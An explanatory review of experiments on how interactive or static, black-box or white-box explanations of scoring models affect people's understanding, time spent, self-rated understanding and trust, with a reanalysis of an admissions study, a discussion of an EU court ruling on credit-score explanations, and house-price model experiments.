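# Interactive and static explanations of AI models, and showing a model's internals: effects on comprehension, time and users' confidence in their understanding

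## What is being compared and how understanding is measured

Organizations use AI models to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a university. Most people affected by these decisions are not algorithm experts and cannot tell how a model got from their details to its output. Some laws now entitle them to information about this. As Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. That phrase does not specify what form the explanation should take. Researchers have since compared different forms in experiments, usually by giving groups of people different explanations of the same model and testing what each group understood.

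### Four explanations of one rejection

Suppose a woman applies to rent an apartment. The landlord uses a scoring model, a program that calculates a score from a few facts about each applicant and recommends rejecting anyone who scores below a cutoff. She scores below the cutoff and asks why. The landlord could give her any of four explanations.

| | Static (she can only read or browse) | Interactive (she can act on it) |
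|---|---|---|
| Black-box (inputs and outputs only) | A page of a dozen sample applicants, each with the model's recommendation | A form that holds her own details; she changes her income and sees whether the recommendation changes |
| White-box (the computation as well) | The same page, plus the points each applicant got for each fact, and the cutoff | The same form, plus the points for each fact, which move as she changes it |

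An explanation is interactive if users can change what it shows, whether by changing the model's inputs, choosing which questions to ask about the model, or stepping through its parts. A page of fixed examples is static even if users can scroll through it, because scrolling doesn't change what the page contains.

Whether an explanation is interactive and whether it shows the model's internals are independent choices. An interactive black-box tool feels open because it responds to the user, but it reveals nothing about how the model computes its score, while a static white-box page shows the whole computation. If people learn more from an interactive white-box tool than from a static black-box page, researchers can't tell whether the interaction or the view of the internals made the difference. They have to test all four combinations to separate the two effects. This two-by-two comparison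 goes back to Cheng and colleagues' study of a university admissions algorithm.

### From a readable model to an unreadable one

What a white-box explanation can show depends on the model. The simplest case is a linear scoring model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The landlord's might be:

score = 4 × monthly income in thousands of dollars + 2 × years at current address − 10 × missed payments

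The model recommends approval at 15 or above. The applicant earns $3,000 a month, has lived at her address for four years and has missed one payment, so she scores 12 + 8 − 10 = 10. If she can see the weights, she can calculate how changes to these facts would affect her score. Without the missed payment she would have scored 20, and an extra $1,250 a month would have raised her score from 10 to 15.

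With the interactive black-box form, she could delete the missed payment and see the recommendation flip, or raise her income to $4,000 and see it stay the same (her score would be 14, but the form would not show that). She would learn that the missed payment was decisive, but she would have to try enough combinations to work out that it lowered her score by ten points.

Computer scientists often call linear models intelligible, and in principle they are. But Cheng and colleagues note that researchers knew little about whether ordinary people could use them, especially when the models had many inputs.

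Many models are not linear. A neural network may contain millions of numbers, none of which is "the weight of income", and the effect of a missed payment may depend on everything else in the application. A common substitute is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered a single prediction compared with some baseline.

Suppose the landlord's applicants on average earn $3,500, have lived at their address for 2.5 years and have missed 0.5 payments, which gives a score of 14 + 5 − 5 = 14. The rejected applicant scored 4 points lower. The attributions for the landlord's model divide this difference among her income (−2), her years at the address (+3) and her missed payment (−5).

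With a neural network, software has to estimate such numbers. One method makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs each through the network, and fits a linear model to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights of this stand-in model are the explanation. They describe how the network behaves near one applicant and may be wrong for the next one. Because the method uses only inputs and outputs, its result is closer to a black-box explanation than to a white-box one by the definitions used here, even though a bar chart of these estimates can look just like a chart of a linear model's real weights.

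### What the experiments measure

Objective understanding is a person's score on questions about how the model behaves. Cheng and colleagues adapt a definition on which someone understands an algorithm if they can see which attributes cause its output and can predict how a change in the situation would alter that output. The standard test of prediction is the simulation task, in which the user predicts the model's output for a given input. For the landlord's model, a question might run: "An applicant earns $5,000 a month, has lived at her address for three years and has missed one payment. Will the model recommend approval or rejection?" (Approval: she scores 16.)

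Someone who guesses blindly between two possible outputs is right half the time, so the chance level is 50%. If the model had four possible outputs, from strong reject to strong accept, the chance level would be 25%, and a score of 60% would be 35 points above chance instead of 10. If the right answer is "rejection" in eight cases out of ten, a person who has noticed only that most applicants fail can score 80% by always answering "rejection". When the output is a number, such as a price, researchers measure how far the user's guess is from the model's output.

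Common sense also inflates scores. Almost anyone would guess that a missed payment hurts an application, even without an explanation. Cheng and colleagues hid the names of some inputs so that participants could not answer from general knowledge. Another remedy is to include a control group that gets no real explanation, to measure how well people score using common sense alone.

Self-reported understanding is the user's own rating of how well they understand the model. In the admissions study, participants rated one statement, "I understand the admission algorithm", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

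Extra time is how much longer people spend with one explanation than with another. It is hard to interpret when participants can take as long as they like, because it is partly a drawback and partly more exposure to the explanation. People who spend longer with a tool may learn more just because of the additional time.

Cognitive load is the mental effort a task demands. Researchers measure it by asking people to rate it or by testing their memory, because a demanding task should leave less capacity for remembering things. Some infer it from how long people take, which is weaker evidence, since a user may spend longer on a tool because it is hard or because it is interesting.

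Trust in the model is separate from all of these. Cheng and colleagues define it as the "confident expectation that one's vulnerability will not be exploited" and measure it with ratings. The rejected applicant could come to understand the landlord's model perfectly and trust it less as a result. Trust ratings also differ from behavior such as over-reliance, which means following a model's output when it is wrong. Researchers have to observe over-reliance in people's decisions.

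### Why a rating can part from a test score

People who say they understand a model may not, which is inconvenient because a rating takes seconds to collect and a good test takes work to write. The best-known evidence for this gap comes from experiments on everyday devices that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002.

Rozenblit and Keil first taught participants to use a 7-point scale, using explanations of a crossbow to illustrate what a 1, a 4 and a 7 should mean (Wilson, *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*). According to *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024), participants then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zipper and a can opener, and wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them. Next, they tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, such as how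 to pick a cylinder lock, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding again at intervals.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to write an explanation, and lower still after the test question. Nobody had taught them anything about zippers or locks by then, and they had only discovered what they could not explain. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand a mechanism better than they do until they are asked to explain it or tested on it. Gaviria and Corredor cite an estimate from two of the original studies that puts the illusion at 0.49 standard deviations, or about half the typical distance between an individual rating and the average.

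Wilson reports that ratings fell consistently for causal mechanisms but little or not at all for facts, procedures and narratives, so the drop did not reflect general overconfidence alone. One proposed reason is that people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants to know which buttons to press, not how short-range radio works. People may then mistake knowing how to operate a thing for knowing how it works. If so, interactive explanations seem especially prone to this error, because users who have learned to use the sliders may think they understand the model.

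Access to knowledge can have a similar effect. Wilson describes an experiment in which people rated their understanding of made-up phenomena higher when they read that scientists understood the phenomena and that the information was easy to get. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* extends the idea to information that a search engine or an AI can supply on request. An on-screen explanation might likewise raise users' ratings of their own understanding, whether or not they absorb it.

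Wilson also considers whether the ratings fell because of regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme answers to move toward the average when people answer again. This probably explains at most part of the drop. In a later experiment that Wilson discusses, participants who copied out an explanation also lowered their ratings, but significantly less than those who had to compose one. Regression to the mean alone should have affected both groups about equally.

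The role of mental effort is less clear. Gaviria and Corredor had students rate their understanding of historical events while holding dot patterns and syllables in memory. The extra load had no direct effect on the illusion. In an unplanned further analysis, students under high load did worse on the memory tasks, and worse memory performance was correlated with a larger illusion, meaning that students overestimated their understanding more.

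People can also rate their understanding too low. Someone can do well on a test and still give herself a low rating, for instance because the explanation made her aware of complications that the test didn't cover. How far a study's ratings can be trusted also depends on whether participants gave them before or after the test, since taking the test can lower them, and on whether participants learned what the numbers on the scale meant. If the item says only "I understand the algorithm", each person has to decide what a 5 means.

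### Reading the numbers

Most of these experiments assign explanations to participants at random, so people who already know a lot about algorithms, or who are unusually patient, are not systematically concentrated in one group. If one group then scores higher by more than chance would readily produce, the explanation is the likely cause. If participants chose their own explanation, keen users who would score well with either type might choose the interactive one, making it hard to tell whether the explanation had improved their scores.

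Researchers commonly report results as regression coefficients. A regression is an equation fitted to the data, and for the two-by-two comparison it looks like this:

score = a + b × interactive + c × white-box + d × (interactive × white-box)

"Interactive" and "white-box" are each 1 if the participant's explanation had that property and 0 if it did not. Suppose the average scores on a twelve-question quiz are 5 for static black-box, 6 for interactive black-box, 6.5 for static white-box and 8 for interactive white-box. Then a, the static black-box score, is 5. The gain from interactivity when the internals stay hidden is b, which is 1, and the gain from showing the internals on a static page is c, which is 1.5. With only those two gains, the interactive white-box group would average 7.5. It averages 8, so d, the extra gain from combining the two properties, is 0.5. Statisticians call d an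 interaction, a term unrelated to whether the explanation is interactive.

Every coefficient comes with a standard error, which measures how far the estimate would typically be from the true value if researchers repeated the experiment with new participants. Values within about two standard errors of the estimate fit the data reasonably well. If that range excludes zero, researchers call the difference statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that a result at least this large would occur less than 5% of the time if there were really no difference.

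A study can find no significant difference between two groups even when a real difference exists. Suppose two groups of 40 people take a quiz, the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 2.5, and one group averages one more correct answer than the other. The standard error of the difference is about 0.56, so the plausible range for the difference runs from roughly −0.1 to 2.1. That range includes zero, so the result is not significant, but the data are as consistent with a gain of two questions as with no gain. With 160 people in each group, the standard error would halve and the same one-question difference would be significant.

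According to Gaviria and Corredor's planning, a study needs 64 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the illusion of explanatory depth. With the same number of people, it would have about a 30% chance of detecting an effect half that size.

A related mistake is to compare whether two effects are statistically significant instead of comparing their sizes. Suppose interactivity raises self-reported understanding by 0.6 points and showing the internals raises it by 0.3, each with a standard error of 0.25. The difference between these gains is 0.3, with a standard error of about 0.35 if the estimates are independent, so it could easily be due to chance. Although only the gain from interactivity is significant, it would be wrong to conclude that interactivity makes people feel they understand and that seeing the internals does not.

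## An admissions algorithm explained in four ways

Cheng and colleagues told participants that an algorithm made admission decisions for a master's program at a US public university. Each participant then got one of four explanations of the algorithm or, for comparison, almost no explanation. The researchers chose admissions partly because universities were increasingly using algorithms to profile applicants, and partly because many of the people they could recruit online had some experience of applying. They recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, where about half of the workers had a bachelor's degree.

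### The algorithm and the tools

The researchers built the algorithm without using any real applicant's data. They generated 100 student profiles that matched public statistics on a university's applicants. Two of the researchers sorted the profiles by hand into strong reject, weak reject, weak accept and strong accept, drawing on their own experience of admissions there. The researchers then fitted a linear model with fifteen attributes to these judgments and divided its range of scores into the four decisions. The model scored 0.88 on a common measure of how well a model separates categories, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

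People like those the algorithm would affect helped design the explanations. In a first workshop, three prospective students and two current ones sketched ideas on paper with an algorithm expert, two interface designers and a professor who had served on the admissions committee. The researchers turned the sketches into prototypes and tried them on three more prospective or current students. One said it was unclear whether the interactive tool had registered a change, so the team added a loading animation and made the tool refresh its decision after every adjustment, even if the decision stayed the same. Such confirmation matters a lot in a black-box tool, because users often learn only that the decision didn't change.

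All four finished tools displayed an applicant as a card with the fifteen attributes and the algorithm's decision. They differed as follows:

- The white-box tools added a bar made of colored segments, one for each attribute's contribution to the total, with the boundaries between the four decisions marked along it.
- The interactive tools let users change any attribute and watch the decision update.
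- The static tools let users scroll through a fixed set of applicants. The black-box version had 20, five for each decision.

A fifth group, the control group, got a page that only listed the attributes.

### The quiz

The study ran in August 2018 with 202 US adults. The researchers dropped three who failed an attention check and randomly assigned people to the five groups, about 40 to each. About 70% said they knew little or nothing about algorithms, and 7% said they knew a lot. Participants could spend as long as they wanted with their explanation. They earned $2, plus a bonus of up to $3 based on how many quiz questions they got right.

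Three of the quiz's twelve questions concerned attributes whose names the researchers had hidden, so that general knowledge would not help. For example, participants saw an applicant's profile and had to say whether raising "Unnamed Attribute 1" from 40 to 70 would help the applicant, hurt her or make no difference.

For four questions, participants had to choose which of several changes would most improve an applicant's chances, such as raising her verbal or quantitative score on the GRE (a standardized test for graduate school applicants) from 150 to 165. For the other five, they had to predict the algorithm's decision on a profile or pick which of three applicants had the best chance.

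Someone guessing blindly would get about one of the three unnamed-attribute questions right and between one and two of the five predictions. If the four questions about changes each had two options, as the GRE example does, guessing would add two more, for a total of roughly 4.3 to 4.7. The control group's average of 4.63 falls within that range, though the range is only an estimate because the paper does not list the options for every question.

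### What people learned, and how long they took

The table gives each group's average, with its difference from the control group in parentheses. A dagger marks the differences that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Group | Correct answers (of 12) | Minutes | Self-reported understanding (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.63 | 4.81 | 4.70 |
| Static black-box | 5.18 (+0.55) | 5.87 (+1.06) | 4.98 (+0.28) |
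| Static white-box | 5.97 (+1.34†) | 7.52 (+2.71) | 5.00 (+0.30) |
| Interactive black-box | 6.94 (+2.31†) | 10.04 (+5.23†) | 5.34 (+0.64†) |
| Interactive white-box | 7.50 (+2.87†) | 11.88 (+7.07†) | 5.39 (+0.69†) |

Both interactive groups scored higher than the control group, took longer and rated their understanding higher. The static white-box group differed significantly only in its score, and the static black-box group, which scrolled through 20 sample applicants, did not differ significantly on any of the three measures. Cheng and colleagues write in the text that all four explanations raised scores significantly, but their table shows that the static black-box gain was not significant. That gain was 0.55 questions with a standard error of 0.45, so the true gain could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to about one and a half questions.

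The best group still got more than a third of the questions wrong, even though its members could see every contribution and try out any change. The model was also linear, and linear models are among the easiest to explain.

People in the control group, who had seen a list of attributes, did about as well as they would have by guessing, yet they rated their understanding at 4.70, above the scale's midpoint of 4. The most successful group got 62% more answers right than the control group but rated its understanding only 0.69 points higher. The ratings seem to have depended little on what people had learned.

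Seeing the internals helps even people who can already change the inputs. One likely reason is that the algorithm has only four possible decisions, so many changes to the inputs do not alter the decision. If a black-box user raises Unnamed Attribute 1 from 40 to 70 and the decision remains "weak reject", the attribute may have no weight, or too little to push this applicant over a boundary. A white-box user can see the attribute's segment of the bar grow. If this explanation is right, the white-box advantage should be largest on questions about single attributes. The researchers did not report scores for each kind of question, so this cannot be checked.

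### How much of the gain comes from extra time?

The groups that learned most also spent the most time. Dividing each group's gain in correct answers by its extra minutes gives these rates, which are an inference from the published table and not a result that the researchers reported:

- static black-box: 0.55 / 1.06 = 0.52 correct answers per extra minute
- static white-box: 1.34 / 2.71 = 0.49
- interactive black-box: 2.31 / 5.23 = 0.44
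- interactive white-box: 2.87 / 7.07 = 0.41

The rates are similar and, if anything, slightly lower for the interactive tools. A single rate of 0.43 correct answers per minute would predict all four gains to within a fifth of a question. The data are therefore consistent with people learning at about the same pace from any of the explanations, and doing better with the interactive tools because they spend longer on them.

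This does not prove that the extra time raised scores. The rate for the static black-box group is close to meaningless, because neither its gain in score nor its extra time is distinguishable from zero. More importantly, participants chose how long to spend. People may have left the static pages early because they had already learned all they could from a fixed set of profiles, in which case making them stay for ten minutes would not have raised their scores. If so, the interactive tool works by giving people something useful to do with the extra minutes. To find out, researchers would have to give every group the same amount of time, or test how scores rise with time in each group.

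A university that puts an explanation on its website can't make applicants read it for ten minutes, so a tool that people use for longer is valuable whatever the reason. But this experiment doesn't show whether acting on an explanation teaches more than reading one, and later work hasn't settled the question. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, lists the admissions experiment as a positive result among mixed findings on interactive explanations.

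### The headline figures are too high

Cheng and colleagues emphasize three figures that are not in the table above. They report that participants with interactive explanations answered about two more questions correctly (2.06) than those with static ones, and took 4.75 minutes longer. They also report that participants with white-box explanations answered about one more question correctly (1.09) than those with black-box ones. Judging from the published numbers, all three figures seem to overstate the differences because of how the researchers appear to have handled the control group.

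The figures come from the regression equation introduced earlier, which has no term for the control group, one of the five groups in the study. The control group's explanation was neither interactive nor white-box, so its members count as 0 on both variables, as do members of the static black-box group. The equation therefore pools the two groups in its constant a. With only the other four groups, a would be the average score of the static black-box group.

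The published numbers fit this reading closely. The value of a is 4.88, between the control group's 4.63 and the static black-box group's 5.18. Adding 2.06 to 4.88 gives 6.94, the interactive black-box group's average, and adding 1.09 gives 5.97, the static white-box group's average. The same check works for self-ratings and for time, where the baseline of 5.29 minutes plus 4.75 is 10.04.

The 2.06 is therefore the difference between people with the interactive black-box tool and a mixed group, roughly half of whom had seen no explanation beyond a list of attributes, so it doesn't measure the difference between interactive and static explanations. A fairer estimate of that leaves out the control group and subtracts the average of the two static groups from the average of the two interactive ones. For scores, this gives (2.31 + 2.87) / 2 − (0.55 + 1.34) / 2, or about 1.65. The other differences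 can be calculated the same way.

| Comparison | Published | Recalculated without the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive minus static: correct answers | 2.06 | 1.65 |
| Interactive minus static: minutes | 4.75 | 4.3 |
| Interactive minus static: self-rating | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| White-box minus black-box: correct answers | 1.09 | 0.7 |
| White-box minus black-box: minutes | 2.24 | 1.7 |
| White-box minus black-box: self-rating | 0.18 | 0.04 |

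The recalculated differences in correct answers have a standard error of about 0.33, based on the standard errors in the paper. The advantage of interactive explanations is five times that, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The advantage of white-box explanations is about twice its standard error, so it is borderline significant. It may well be real, but the evidence for it is considerably weaker than the paper suggests.

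The claim that interactivity helps *more* than seeing the internals is also less secure than it looks. Subtracting the white-box advantage from the interactive advantage cancels out the groups that had both properties or neither, leaving the interactive black-box group's score minus the static white-box group's score. That difference is 0.97 with a standard error of about 0.47, which is again borderline. The interactive black-box group also spent two and a half minutes longer than the static white-box group.

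Interactivity and visible internals showed no sign of reinforcing each other. Seeing the internals added 0.79 correct answers for users of static explanations and 0.56 for users of interactive ones, a difference far smaller than its margin of error.

### Did seeing the internals make people doubt themselves?

People with white-box explanations scored higher than people with black-box ones but did not rate their understanding significantly higher. Cheng and colleagues offered two possible reasons. The bar chart may show people how complex the algorithm is, so they underestimate how well they understand it. Or the chart may take mental effort to read, which may reduce their confidence.

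Both ideas are plausible, but the researchers tested neither. They didn't ask participants how complex the algorithm seemed or how hard they had worked, and they gave no memory test. White-box users spent 1.7 minutes longer, but the difference was not statistically significant. Time would be a poor substitute anyway, because the researchers' measure included both using the tool and answering the quiz. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a study of AI-written explanations, committed in advance not to treat time on a page as a measure of cognitive load. Its timer kept running while participants entered their ratings, and they could switch to another browser tab.

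It is also doubtful that there is an effect to explain. White-box users, who saw the model's internals, rated their own understanding 0.02 points higher than black-box users did with the static tools and 0.05 points higher with the interactive ones, whereas self-doubt should have lowered their ratings. The average difference of 0.04 has a standard error of roughly 0.19, so the true effect could be a modest drop or a modest rise.

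A more careful version of the claim is that white-box users should have felt more confident because they had learned more, but something kept their confidence down. The table allows a rough estimate of the shortfall. Interactive explanations raised scores by 1.65 questions and self-ratings by 0.38 points, or about 0.23 points per extra correct answer. At that rate, the 0.7 extra correct answers from seeing the internals should have raised self-ratings by about 0.15 points. They rose by 0.04, so the shortfall is about 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. That is well within the margin of error, so no theory about complexity or workload is needed to explain it.

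The experiment also does not establish that interactive explanations raise confidence more than white-box ones do. The paper reports a significant gain in self-ratings from interactivity and no significant gain from seeing the internals, but the difference between these gains equals the interactive black-box group's rating minus the static white-box group's. That difference is 5.34 − 5.00 = 0.34, with a standard error of about 0.28, so it could easily be due to chance.

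These results are harder to interpret because they rely on a single rating item. The paper mentions no training in what the numbers on the scale meant, and it does not specify whether people rated themselves before or after the quiz. If the quiz came first, its twelve hard questions may have made the groups' ratings more similar.

Other papers have nonetheless repeated the conjecture. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) summarize the admissions study by writing that self-reported understanding did not rise for this kind of explanation, "possibly due to information overload". They keep the "possibly", but Cheng and colleagues used the phrase "information overload" only for a risk they saw before running the experiment. A reader of the summary could easily think that they had found information overload in the results.

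### Trust, education and technical literacy

None of the explanations detectably changed how much people trusted the algorithm. Trust averaged 4.46 on a seven-point scale in the control group and was between 0.02 and 0.24 points higher in the other groups, with standard errors of about 0.27. An effect of half a point in either direction is hard to rule out for most of the groups, but a large one is unlikely.

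Judging by the written answers, this may be because many people's objections had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. One participant thought it reliable because it considered many factors but was "still uneasy about the idea of a machine making the final decision". Others thought that an algorithm could not recognize exceptional cases, or wanted to make their case to an admissions officer in an interview. Learning how much weight the algorithm gives a GRE score does not address any of these concerns, and it may confirm some of them.

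The hidden attribute names also caused distrust. One participant complained that "the mystery variables have a lot of weight". The researchers reply that the unnamed attributes cannot have distorted the comparison, because every group saw them, including the control group. That seems right for understanding but less convincing for trust. People in the control group could see that some attributes were unnamed, but only people with an explanation could discover how much those attributes mattered. Hiding the names may therefore have lowered trust most among the people who had learned most, and masked a gain in trust that explanations would otherwise have produced. A real university would presumably name all of its criteria.

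The paper's abstract also includes the broader claim that trust did not depend on how well people understood the algorithm. The groups differed in understanding but not in trust, which is only indirect evidence for this, because the published table has no analysis relating individual quiz scores to trust.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether how well the explanations worked depended on people's education or technical literacy, and found no significant differences. They measured technical literacy by asking people how familiar they were with everyday uses of algorithms, such as spam filters, and how much programming they had done. The result would be welcome if true, because explanations that helped only graduates would be of limited use for a right that belongs to everyone.

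In the pooled baseline group, people with a bachelor's degree got 1.11 more answers right than people without one. In the regression, interactive explanations shrank this advantage by an estimated 0.90 and white-box explanations by 0.55. Each estimate has a standard error of nearly 0.7, so the data cannot show whether the explanations nearly closed the gap or left it as it was. An experiment with 40 people per group can detect only very large differences of this kind.

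In the same baseline group, people with more technical literacy rated their understanding higher, by 0.59 points for each point of literacy, and trusted the algorithm more, but they did not get more answers right (the estimate is −0.31, with a standard error of 0.25). Familiarity with technology apparently made people feel they understood the algorithm but did not help them predict it. This mismatch between confidence and comprehension is clearer than any the researchers found when comparing white-box and black-box explanations.

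These regressions also provide a weak test of whether the bar chart overwhelmed people. If it did, people with little technical background should have lost the most confidence from seeing it. The estimate is in that direction, with white-box explanations raising self-ratings by 0.18 points more for each extra point of technical literacy, but its standard error is 0.20. The same regression's white-box effect of −1.08 on self-ratings is little evidence that the explanations made people doubt their understanding, because it applies only to a hypothetical person with no degree and a literacy score of zero. Its standard error is 1.00, so it is also compatible with no effect.

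### Prior intuition and an open tool

Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, object that the admissions study did not account for people's intuition. Participants never predicted the algorithm's decisions before seeing an explanation, so some may have answered correctly from what they already believed about admissions. Mindlin and colleagues therefore argue that the study's researchers cannot conclusively credit the explanations with the improvement. In their own experiment, they tested people before and after the explanation.

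The objection partly holds for individuals, because without a first test nobody can tell how much any one participant learned. It matters much less for the comparison between groups. Because the researchers assigned people at random, intuition should be about equally good in every group, and the control group shows how well people do with it. The unnamed attributes also weaken the objection, although only three questions were directly about them. A first test would have made the comparison more precise, since subtracting each person's starting score removes some of the variation between people. That would have been useful for effects as close to the threshold of significance as the white-box advantage.

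The paper is ambiguous about whether participants still had the explanation in front of them during the quiz. Cheng and colleagues write in their description of the procedure that participants "explored the interface and then completed a survey", which suggests that they had finished with the tool before the quiz. But in the results they describe the recorded time as time spent "using the explanation interfaces to answer quiz questions".

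If the tool stayed open during the quiz, the interactive groups had a large advantage. They could enter the profile from a question and copy down the decision, while the static groups would have had to find a similar applicant among the fixed profiles and guess. The quiz would then have measured how well people could look up answers, and some of the extra time would have been spent doing so.

The scores suggest that people did not consistently use the interactive tool to look up answers. Someone who looked up every answer should have scored close to 12, but the interactive groups averaged about 7, even though each correct answer earned them money. Either the tool was closed, or most people did not bother to copy fifteen values for each question. Some lookup could still explain part of the difference between the interactive and static groups, and this is probably the most serious uncertainty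 about the study's main result.

Looking up answers can still be useful. A rejected applicant who wants to know whether retaking the GRE would help can keep the tool open while she decides. But the researchers set out to measure whether people understood the algorithm well enough to predict its decisions, which is different from being able to get an answer from a tool.

### What the EU's highest court accepts as an explanation

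The European law that Cheng and colleagues cite does not specify what form "meaningful information about the logic" of a decision should take. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that question for a court in Vienna in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22).

A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her not creditworthy enough. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit, which made the refusal more puzzling.

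An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the company should give her the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her on each factor, and the ranges of data that would have earned the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the information. This amounts to a static white-box explanation with a large set of examples.

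The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand either. A company must explain its system even if it is complex. The judges suggested that, in a case like this one, the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

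The judges rejected a complex formula on its own. Their ruling is easy to misread as a general preference for black-box explanations, because a statement of how different data would have changed the result is a black-box explanation. A bar showing how much each attribute counted is much easier to read than a formula, and in the admissions experiment even people who could only look at such bars did better than the control group.

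The experiment provides less evidence about the kind of statement the judges suggested. Its static black-box page showed other applicants, but not what would have happened if a particular applicant's data had been different. The closest match is the interactive black-box tool, which let people find this out for themselves and raised scores by 2.31 questions. However, a company could comply with a sentence or two instead, and the experiment did not test an explanation like that.

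Langenbucher and Bauer add in *Explaining Credit Scores* that a company choosing which changes to describe can pick those that make its decisions look reasonable, and that a customer without access to the model would find this very hard to notice. They think the judges were wrong to treat the formula as useless to consumers, since experts could simplify or audit it on consumers' behalf. They propose that a neutral body, probably a public one, should have access to the model and produce standardized explanations.

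An interactive tool would remove part of this problem, because the customer would choose which changes to try. She would still have to trust that the company had connected the tool to the model it really used. The Austrian woman had good reason to doubt that, since the score she received pointed to the opposite of the phone company's decision.

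## House-price models with visible or hidden weights

The admissions experiment tested whether people could predict an algorithm's decisions, but it gave them no chance to catch its mistakes. People who work with a model also need to know when to overrule it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments that tested both abilities. In them, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, nearly all with the help of a model. The researchers pre-registered the experiments, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out favorable comparisons afterward.

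### Two models, one set of prices

The researchers took apartment sales from 2013 to 2015 on New York's Upper West Side and fitted a linear model with two inputs:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

They then fitted a second model that kept these three numbers and added weights for six more inputs, such as the number of bedrooms, the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Both models explained 82% of the variation in prices. The researchers rounded all predictions to the nearest $100,000 and chose typical apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions matched. Every participant with a model therefore saw the same predicted prices for these apartments.

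Participants saw either the two-input or the eight-input model, with its weights either visible (a white-box explanation) or hidden (a black-box explanation). All four explanations were static. A fifth group had no model.

Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, so people with the two-input model had six facts that the model didn't use. Decision researchers call this the broken-leg problem. A model may be very good at predicting whether someone will go to the movies this week, but anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction.

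The first experiment had 1,250 participants from Mechanical Turk, about 250 per group, and paid each a flat $2.50. Those with a model went through these steps:

1. They read instructions, which included a plain description of the weights if their model's weights were visible, and had to say correctly how many inputs the model used.
2. In a learning phase, they saw ten apartments. For each one they saw the model's price, gave their own estimate and then learned what the apartment had sold for.
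3. In the test phase, they saw twelve new apartments and began each one by guessing what the model would predict. This is the simulation task.
4. They saw the model's actual prediction.
5. They gave their own estimate of the sale price, this time without learning the answer.

The first ten test apartments were typical. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the models priced them far too high. These two always came last because people tend to trust a model less once they have seen it make a mistake.

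### Two visible weights helped people predict the model, and eight did not

The table gives average results for the ten typical apartments in the first experiment.

| Group | Error in guessing the model's price | Distance between own estimate and the model's price | Error in estimating the sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, visible weights | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Two inputs, hidden weights | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
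| Eight inputs, visible weights | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Eight inputs, hidden weights | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

Seeing the weights cut the average error on the simulation task by more than a third when the model had two inputs, but raised it by $22,000 when the model had eight. That increase is about twice the standard error implied by the published statistics. A second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and all prices divided by ten, in case New York's prices had confused people, and found the same pattern. In this experiment, the average error with two inputs was $12,000 with visible weights and $20,000 with hidden ones. With eight inputs, it was $26,000 with visible weights and $22,000 with hidden ones.

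So a white-box explanation can make a model harder to predict. In the admissions experiment, seeing the internals seemed to help even though the algorithm had fifteen attributes, but there a bar chart added up the contributions. Here people had to combine the weights themselves. One of the eight was also puzzling, because the model subtracted money for each additional room. (It did so to compensate for having already counted the bedrooms and bathrooms.)

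Even the most successful group was off by $132,000 on average, although anyone who used the display to work out the two-input formula would have been within $50,000 of the rounded price. This suggests that many people made a rough guess instead. They were paid a flat amount, so they had little financial reason to do the calculation.

### Did people follow the model more closely?

On typical apartments, having a model made participants' estimates much more accurate, but they lost part of the benefit by adjusting the model's prices. People with a model had an average error of $232,000 to $248,000, compared with $331,000 for people without one. According to the errors listed in the paper's appendix, copying the two-input model's price every time would have given an average error of about $178,000.

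Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected people to stay closest to the two-input model with visible weights. Their planned test found no significant difference between people who used that model and people who used the eight-input model with hidden weights ($155,000 against $151,000). The second experiment gave the same result.

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants gave estimates for all twelve apartments before they had heard of any model. They then went through the apartments again, saw their first estimate and the model's price, and gave a final estimate. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance to the model's price that a person moves:

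weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $900,000, sees a model price of $1.3 million and settles on $1.1 million has moved halfway toward the model's price, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight of advice was 0.64 for the two-input model with visible weights and 0.60 for the eight-input model with hidden weights, again not a significant difference. Labeling the hidden-weights model "Model" or "Human Expert" did not significantly affect the result either.

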